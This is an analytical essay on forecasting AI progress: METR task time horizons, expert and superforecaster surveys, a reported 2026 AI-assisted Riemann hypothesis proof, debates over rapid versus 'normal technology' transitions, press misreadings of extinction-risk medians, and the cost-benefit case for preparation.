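An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times people on software tasks, has an AI attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to its success rate. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The 80% horizon is shorter, because an AI succeeds more reliably on shorter tasks.

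In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel to forecast the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. This was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and less than half an hour short of the other two.

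Todd had forecast about six hours and thought in October that this was on track. METR's list of 80% horizons in that series ends with the May result. The technology writer Naam puts the same model's horizon at four hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. That would already exceed all three medians, but the institute's figure is more precise.

Newer figures use the lower standard. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that public models now reach up to 27 hours at 50% success on new, harder tasks. It would be a serious mistake to set this beside a forecast of 3.4 hours at 80%. If h is the 50% horizon and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the chance of completing a task of length t is

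P(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^b]

Setting P to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h × 4^(−1/b). If h is 27 hours, the 80% horizon is nearly seven hours when b is 1 and under three hours when b is 0.6. So a 50% horizon of 27 hours could mean that AI has reached double the horizon in the LEAP forecast or that it still falls slightly short.

The measurements are also noisy. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's estimate of a 12-hour time horizon at 50% success for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a range of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few were left that could show the limits of its abilities. With a range that wide, a forecast can match the estimate or miss it by an hour or two through luck.

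Forecasters often extend the trend in AI time horizons, the length of tasks AI can complete, by assuming that each doubling is equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption with results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as difficult for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If nothing else had sped up, a forecaster who extended the rapid early gains would have expected too much progress later.

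### The Millennium Prize Problem

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven questions in mathematics that the Clay Mathematics Institute listed in 2000. By 2025 mathematicians had solved only one. LEAP panelists estimated the chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of the problems by 2040. Murphy and colleagues report that the median estimate among experts was 60%, with a quarter of them above 81% and another quarter below 30%.

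The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, is on the list. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. He wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

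The proof meets the question's criteria, since the Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven problems and the proof was completed in 2026, before the 2040 deadline. Alpöge guided the approach, so it is debatable whether Claude solved the problem independently, but the question required only that AI "substantially assist." The question was about solving a problem, so the Clay institute's prize requirements of publication and a waiting period don't apply. The proof may not have been the first to qualify, since Todd lists an OpenAI solution in September to another of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow.

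A forecaster who gave 81% has a Brier penalty of 0.04, one who gave 60% has 0.16, and one who gave 30% has 0.49. The optimistic quarter clearly did best on this question. But someone who gives 30% to many unrelated events should see three in ten of them happen, so a single question isn't enough to show that the sceptics reasoned badly.

The timing of the proof is more informative. It came about 1.4 years into the 15.5-year period from the middle of 2025 to the end of 2040. Suppose the median expert thought each year brought the same chance of a solution, as long as nobody had found one yet. A 60% chance over the whole period then implies a chance of 1 − 0.4^(1.4/15.5), or 8%, of a solution that early. By the same calculation, even an expert who gave 81% would have given only a 14% chance, and one who gave 30% would have given 3%. Most experts probably thought a solution was more likely in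 later years, in which case their chances for 2026 were even lower. Todd's own estimate was 7% by the end of 2027.

The AI Impacts respondents of December 2024 were further off. Todd reports that their median date for AI solving an important unsolved problem of this kind was about 2054. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to expect something like the progress of 2026. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit, but executives make many bold claims about AI, and some will come true by luck.

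### From test scores to social change

Good forecasts of test scores need not lead to good forecasts of how AI will affect society. Epoch AI's comparison of short and long timelines helps explain why. Two people, such as Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil in Epoch AI's example, can agree about next year's scores and disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, because one thinks the tests capture most of what matters and the other doesn't. Neither has much reason to change their view when the scores are published.

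The chance of a FrontierMath score of at least 40% by the end of 2025 was 50% on the short-timeline view and 40% on the long-timeline view. The score was 40.7%, which multiplies the odds in favour of short timelines by 0.5 / 0.4, or 1.25. A reader who was undecided between the two views would go from 50% to 56% confidence in short timelines. Correct predictions that both sides made with equal confidence would not change the reader's view, however many there were.

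Tests also leave out much of what people do at work. METR warns that its tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and that its human testers know as little about each project as a new hire would. Someone who already knows the project could finish many of the tasks much faster. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's newer trials, AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

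Using data from inside AI companies, Naam calculates that AI agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The extrapolated benchmark horizons he compares these with are 33 and 41 times longer. Some of that gap comes from the extrapolation. The last 80% horizon METR listed, 3 hours and 6 minutes, is about 12 times OpenAI's figure, close to the tenfold gap that Naam says evaluators already expected between a newcomer and an expert. METR's figure is for an older model, and newer models are better, so the true gap for OpenAI is probably between 12 and 33 times.

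Naam is less convincing when he argues that AI is improving at real work much more slowly than forecasters expect. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. That is fast, though success varied widely with the kind of work, from 25% for writing the code that runs finished models to 79% for monitoring training.

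Forecasters have less evidence to use when predicting AI's effects outside the laboratory. LEAP respondents mostly expected AI to assist with about 4% of work by the end of 2025, and Todd gives the actual figure as 5.7%. The forecast was again too low, but it overestimated growth. Murphy and colleagues note that respondents had seen a starting value of 2%, which economists later revised to 4.1%. People who forecast 4% were therefore expecting AI use to double, whereas it grew by about 40% from the revised figure.

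Errors about society also run in both directions. AI Digest's forecasters expected AI companies to earn half as much revenue as they did, and expected three times as much public concern as there was. Some who expected the most concern thought job losses would cause it, but these had not appeared on the scale they imagined. The revenue is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI improves quickly only on tests, because customers don't pay for test scores. But $30 billion a year is about 0.1% of the American economy, so revenue could grow several times faster than forecast without visibly affecting national output.

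Forecasters also have less practice to learn from. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, a forecasting site, of which 56 concerned AI. The site's forecasts beat a simple statistical rule by 1.25 points on all questions and by 0.88 points on the AI questions. These questions typically ran for months or a few years. Nobody has a long enough record of forecasting social change over fifty years to be scored, and building one would take several working lives. Epoch AI suggests collecting better data on how people use AI, so that forecasters can extend trends for the economy as they already do for benchmarks.

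## Whether a rapid AI transition is a mainstream expert view

Writers who expect AI to transform society within decades often cite surveys to show that they are not alone. In his 2021 essay *AI Timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He wrote that his claims "do not contradict any particular expert consensus". Benjamin Todd concludes in 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* that AGI before 2030 "seems within the range of expert opinion". Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, writes that the question of human extinction from AI has moved "from the margins to mainstream scientific and policy debate".

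These three statements are all defensible, but they claim very little. There is no expert consensus for a probability to contradict, and Karnofsky added that no robust consensus supports his figures. Expert opinion on AGI ranges from "already here" to "never", so even a forecast of AGI in 2300 falls within the range. A debate in respected journals shows that people take a question seriously, but not which answer they favour. Yet any of the three statements could easily lead a reader to believe that most experts expect a rapid AI transition.

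### Four meanings of "mainstream"

The word can mean at least four things here:

- **Majority forecast:** most experts think a rapid AI transition is likely by a stated date.
- **Live possibility:** the typical expert gives it a chance too large to ignore.
- **Minority forecast:** a sizeable minority of experts expects it.
- **Accepted topic:** respected journals, institutes and newspapers discuss it.

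A rapid transition by 2040 is not the majority forecast. Experts on the LEAP panel gave an average chance of 35% that AI would match or exceed the impact of the Industrial Revolution by then, and just over half thought an impact like that of electricity the most likely outcome. In its closest question, AI Impacts asked about the argument that AI research could speed up technological progress more than tenfold within five years. Grace and colleagues point out that a majority of respondents have rated this argument at least about as likely as not since 2016. In 2023, 53% did so, but 71% rated it about as likely as not or *less*. Both figures include the 24% who rated it about as likely as not.

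Nobody has asked AI researchers for the chance of a rapid transition by 2100, but their other answers allow a rough estimate of 56%. In Adamczewski's rerun of the 2023 data, the forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) reaches 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110. Drawing a straight line between those points gives a 61% chance of HLMI by 2070. Respondents saw an 80% chance of a dramatic speed-up in technology within thirty years of HLMI, so the chance of HLMI by 2070 followed by a speed-up within thirty years is 49% (0.61 × 0.8). HLMI arriving between 2070 and 2100 adds about 7 points, assuming the chance of a speed-up rises steadily from 20% after two years to 80% after thirty. The same calculation with the forecast for full automation of labor gives only 31%.

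The answer is above or below 50% depending on whether the organisers asked about "tasks" or "occupations". The estimate also mixes averages with medians, and faster invention is not the same as a changed society. The claim that most experts think a rapid transition is likely this century is therefore unproven, though it could be true.

The typical expert considers a rapid transition a real possibility. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant did not expect an intelligence explosion but gave it "substantial credence". Even if halved, the 35% from LEAP and the lower estimate of 31% would both exceed 15%.

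A rapid AI transition is probably a minority forecast. When Adamczewski pooled the 2023 answers, about a quarter of respondents gave full automation at least a 60% chance by 2048. In the same survey, 29% gave the argument about faster research more than a 60% chance of being correct. Nobody has published how far these two groups overlap, but the overlap is probably large, because people who expect fast progress on one question will often expect it on the other. If they are mostly the same people, around a quarter of the field expects something like a rapid transition.

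A rapid AI transition is clearly a mainstream topic for respectable discussion. A decade ago, *Future progress in artificial intelligence* reported that some people ignored these issues or considered them science fiction. Since then, RAND has published a long report on AGI forecasting, and the World Bank has hosted a talk on how soon AI's transformative effects will unfold. The speaker, Narayanan, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that the process would be slow, so a respected institution's interest in the topic doesn't count as support for the rapid view.

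AI researchers may not realise how much they disagree. Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much their view of when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist differed from the typical AI researcher's. Only 10% answered "a lot", and 44% answered "not much". Since the forecasts differ by decades, some of that 44% must be wrong about what is typical. A journalist who asks one researcher what the field thinks could get a confident but mistaken answer.

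### From capable machines to a changed society

Karnofsky's essay includes a table of estimates for transformative AI, and its first row gives the results of an expert survey. A footnote explains that the survey's figures are really for human-level machine intelligence. He argues that such AI would be enough to transform society, but the survey's respondents had not said so. To get from their HLMI dates to a rapid transition, one needs four premises:

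- **Capability:** machines will become able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.
- **Permission:** companies will build enough of these machines, and governments will let people use them.
- **Adoption:** their use will spread within years or a few decades.
- **Size:** their widespread use will change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

A person can find every premise likely and still doubt the conclusion. If someone gives capability an 80% chance, and each of the three later premises an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the chance that all four hold is 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

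AI Impacts has thorough evidence only on capability, and even there the date depends on the question's wording. It told respondents to consider feasibility rather than adoption, which deliberately excludes whether AI would be permitted or used. The Cybernews poll shows that researchers can believe capable AI has arrived without transforming society. Playtech reports that 22.3% of the poll's respondents think AGI, in the poll's sense, already exists, though AI had not yet transformed the economy when they answered.

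The answers about speed support the idea of a rapid transition more than the answers about economic growth do. The 80% chance of a dramatic speed-up within thirty years of HLMI fits the idea well. But the median LEAP expert expects rich economies to grow 5% a year in 2050 after rapid AI progress, and at that rate output takes 14 years to double. Sarma and colleagues cite Paul Christiano's definition of a "slow takeoff", in which output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Even that four-year doubling requires growth of 19% a year, nearly four times the LEAP forecast.

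Growth was also slow during the Industrial Revolution, so these forecasts are strong evidence against explosive economic growth but only weak evidence against a deep change in how people live.

Scott Alexander gives the most explicit estimates of adoption. In Astral Codex Ten, he gives a 50% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs will exist by 2034. His median estimate is that it will then take another ten years for AI to do half of knowledge work. If the two delays are independent, his figures imply only a little over a one-third chance that this will happen by 2044, the date reached by adding the medians, because either a late arrival or a slow spread could push it past that date.

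Alexander also expects AI to surpass the top human geniuses in most fields about four years after it can do most knowledge work. In most of the futures he considers, superhuman AI would therefore arrive before businesses had finished adopting the earlier kind. If he is right, how fast companies adopted computers is a poor guide to how fast they will adopt AI, because a much more capable machine could help with its own adoption.

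Sarma and colleagues describe another possibility, in which AI improves very quickly inside a few laboratories while the rest of the economy hardly changes. Outsiders would see little until the developers decided to release or use the new systems. Others expect shortages of hardware, data or theoretical insight to slow even automated research, leaving a decade or more between full automation of AI research and superintelligence. People who expect HLMI at the same date can hold either view.

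### AI as a normal technology

The best-known case against a rapid transition comes from Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor. *Lab vs. Life* quotes their forecast that transformative effects "will be slow (on the timescale of decades)". They call AI a "normal" technology, meaning that it is comparable to electricity or the internet, not that it is unimportant.

Narayanan distinguishes four stages in a technology's progress, which are inventing a method, building products with it, early use and adaptation by organisations. An AI code editor, for example, is a product built on language models, which are the method. Its early adopters are people who use it to make simple apps. Companies then have to reorganise their work around it, which usually takes much longer. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes this as a long causal chain, in which benefits and risks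 arise when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it. The guide applies the argument even to AI that improves itself, because many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system.

This view has solid historical support. Sarma and colleagues report that productivity gains from electricity in American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted it. More recently, Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, a prediction he has since withdrawn. According to Prospect, the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has hired 55% more radiologists since 2016.

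Radiology is good evidence that a useful tool need not replace the people who use it. It is weaker evidence about HLMI, because none of the radiology models does everything a radiologist does. A machine that beat people at *every* task would also be better at retraining staff, redesigning hospitals and writing applications to regulators. Some outside limits would remain, because the machine would still need a licence and new power stations would still take time to build.

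Narayanan and Kapoor partly reject the idea of such a machine. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, notes that they consider superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They also expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. Someone who finds superintelligence plausible can therefore accept most of their claims about adoption and still reach a different forecast.

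The two sides disagree less about timing than their labels suggest. A change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution that took thirty years would count as a rapid AI transition, but it would also fit a "timescale of decades". *Lab vs. Life* remarks that "slow timelines ain't what they used to be". The two sides disagree more sharply about how large the change will be. Most LEAP experts think AI's most likely impact by 2040 is one like electricity's, so the normal-technology view is at least as mainstream as the rapid one for the years up to then.

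### What a reported credence expresses

A credence can be interpreted as a betting judgement, so that someone with a 5% credence in an event should be willing to pay up to five cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it happens. This works well for forecasts of next year's benchmark scores, but not for forecasts about 2100. At 4% interest, a dollar paid in 2100 is worth about five and a half cents today, so someone certain of winning would pay no more than that for the ticket, and someone with a 50% credence would pay less than three cents. Bets on human extinction have the further problem that nobody would be alive to collect.

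Other probability estimates come from models. Karnofsky relied partly on an analysis that compares the computing power needed to train AI with that of the human brain. That analysis put the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at about 80%. Another analysis, based only on how long people had been trying to build such AI, how much they had invested and their lack of success so far, put it at 20%. Such figures depend on the model's assumptions and are useful mainly to readers who can judge them. The published AI Impacts curves are also partly model output, since the organisers fit and average them.

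People produced most survey answers because somebody asked them for a number. Alexander, who is unusually frank about how this feels, calls one of his estimates a "hand-wavey attempt to multiply some of the others" and says he chose ten years for adoption partly so that experts would not shout at him too much. Many AI researchers had thought about the subject less than he has and probably answered even more loosely.

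An improvised number can still reflect a real attitude. In the 2023 survey, 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, and 54% said that making advanced AI do what people really want was a very important problem or among the most important in the field. Respondents did not generally think this problem was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. These answers fit a group that takes the danger seriously without expecting disaster, as a median of 5% would suggest, but they wouldn't help anyone decide between 3% and 8%.

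Kauk shows that a respondent can give a precise answer without any belief behind it. In November 2026 he asked 241 language models AI Impacts' general question about extinction or disempowerment. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% among the human researchers surveyed in 2023. Kauk thinks the models probably echo published polls and other human writing, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. A person who checks an expert survey by asking a chatbot may therefore get an answer that repeats the survey but leaves out most of the disagreement among experts.

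### How newspapers misread the 5%

In 2023, the median answer to that question among the 1,321 AI researchers who responded was 5%. Several news outlets misreported this result when it came out in 2024.

Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* opened by reporting a 5% chance that AI would "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". This presents the median of a wide range of opinions as a single finding and omits that the question also covered disempowerment. The figure also comes from the wrong question, since the version about losing control of AI had a median of 10%.

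Felton (2024), in *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*, called 5% the mean, but it was the median. The mean was 16.2%, or 14.4% for the version of the question limited to the next 100 years. The difference matters because a median doesn't reflect how extreme the higher answers are. If 51 of 100 people answer 5% and the other 49 answer 90%, the median is 5% and the mean is 47%.

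In the same example, nearly half of the group thinks a catastrophe is very likely, so 5% isn't the share of experts who believe in one. In the actual survey, 41% to 51% of respondents gave a catastrophe at least a 10% chance, depending on the version of the question.

Press coverage also misreported the survey's dates. The Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024) reported a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans on all 39 of the survey's sample tasks by 2047, but that date was for every task people do. Respondents dated the 39 sample tasks separately and expected most of them within ten years. The newspaper also listed wiring a new house among the tasks expected within a decade, but the forecast for wiring was 17 years.

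Portfolio warns its readers that the survey's percentages, including the 5%, don't come from measured frequencies. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a September 2026 Bloomberg article, says that nobody knows whether AI will kill everyone, and that the next best answer is "probably not", with a worryingly high chance that it will.

Katja Grace told New Scientist that the general belief that the risk isn't tiny is "much more telling than the exact percentage". This is a sensible way to report the result because it would still hold if the median changed from 5% to 10%.

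### How far to defer to the experts

Karnofsky gives one of the best arguments against relying on AI researchers alone, comparing it to relying on companies that develop solar panels or extract oil to forecast climate change. These companies know part of the subject, but forecasting differs from building things. He also notes that no academic field studies when transformative AI will arrive. The question draws on computer science, neuroscience, economics and history, and he thinks it resembles predicting an election more than studying how governments work.

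The number of respondents gives less protection against error than it seems to. An average of many guesses can be accurate even when the individual guesses are poor, but only if their errors largely cancel out. If any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ, then n people are worth only as much as

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent people. For the 1,580 respondents of 2024 and a correlation of 0.1, the result is about ten. Nobody has measured the correlation for AI timelines, but researchers who read the same papers and react to the same new models must share some errors.

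Some well-known forecasters' opinions are not independent. 80,000 Hours lists the forecasting group Samotsvety as one of five sources of opinion. Eli Lifland, one of Samotsvety's leaders, is also part of the AI Futures Project. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the project's *AI 2027*, writes that he mostly defers to its dates and sides with Lifland's later ones. Treating Samotsvety, the AI Futures Project and Alexander as three separate opinions would therefore count Lifland's influence three times.

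Reviews of the evidence add to this double counting. Sarma and colleagues cite both the AI Impacts survey and Todd's review as signs that expectations have shifted, but the review's section on AI researchers is about the same survey. They also disclose that language models, which have learned from the same published forecasts, wrote most of their report's first draft, and that people checked the facts and references.

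Disagreement among respondents is another reason for caution. As Grace and colleagues observe, when answers differ widely, few of them can be close to the truth. Forecasters also have no record of success in predicting AGI. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of a limited set of old predictions, which found that people tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead regardless of when they made the forecast.

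Still, it is hard to name a group better informed about AI than the experts surveyed. People who dismiss the surveys usually rely on their own impressions, which also have no record of success and rest on less knowledge. The errors found so far don't clearly support the doubters either, since experts in recent years have more often expected AI milestones too late than too early.

It helps to split the question by subject and defer to each profession only on the subject it studies. For AI researchers, that subject is AI capability. No group has shown that it can combine these separate judgments into one forecast, so the overall figure deserves less trust than any of its parts.

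Even limited deference to experts can change a reader's estimate substantially. LEAP's experts give transformative AI by 2040 a 35% chance on average. A reader who gives it 2%, and who puts a quarter of the weight on the experts' view and three quarters on their own, would arrive at 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 35%, or about 10%. Deference can also lower an estimate, though people who cite the surveys to persuade sceptics rarely mention this. An enthusiast who starts at 90% and gives the experts half the weight should come down to about 63%.

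### Preparing for a modest chance

Many writers argue that the exact probability doesn't matter, because even a modest chance justifies preparation. 80,000 Hours compares the situation to an airplane that 30% of experts say will explode. A passenger who did nothing because there was no consensus would be making a serious mistake. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that many risk frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable" and would normally require measures to reduce it.

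The airplane makes the choice look too easy, because a passenger can take another flight at little cost. Slowing AI could delay useful medicines, and L.A. Times reports a suspicion among some cynics that leading companies want regulation because it would keep out new competitors. Whether a measure is worthwhile depends on its cost C, the probability p of the harm, the size L of the loss, and the fraction r of the loss that the measure would prevent. It pays on average if

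p × r × L > C

If there is a 10% chance of harm and a measure would prevent 5% of the loss, a government should spend up to 0.5% of what it stands to lose on that measure. If the measure would prevent nothing, it isn't worth any money, however likely the harm is. Sarma and colleagues raise a similar objection, that decision-makers can learn little from a bare forecast of 20% about whether a particular action would change the outcome.

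Critics can also object that this kind of argument can make a tiny probability seem to justify almost any expense, as long as the disaster described is large enough. This objection is strong against arguments that rest on precise extinction estimates, because small percentages depend heavily on how the organisers ask for them. It is much weaker against preparing for a rapid transition, because experts put the chance of one in the tens of per cent.

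Karnofsky considers a sceptic who finds the community discussing these ideas too small, uniform and inward-looking, and who wants to wait for a mature field of experts. He agrees with this description of the community but argues that by the time such a field exists, it may be too late to act, as it would have been if climate change had happened much faster. He adds that taking the hypothesis seriously is the best way to attract people who can refute it. This is a good reason to publish and test the arguments but a weaker reason to act on them, because a wrong idea can attract attention for years before somebody finds the mistake.

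The optimists quoted in the L.A. Times note that most predicted disasters, such as the Y2K bug, never happened because people adjusted and fixed the problems. But fixing a problem in time is a form of preparation, so the Y2K example supports early work at least as much as it supports staying calm. Narayanan and Kapoor would focus that work mainly on how people deploy AI, where they think society has the most control.

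Sarma and colleagues recommend preparing a response to a rapid transition without first agreeing on how likely it is, as military planners do for an unlikely war. They suggest reassessing plans when AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or when it automates more than half of AI research. Governments can wait to adjust employment policy until they see jobs changing, but security measures have to come earlier because a dangerous AI system could do harm before most businesses have started to use it.
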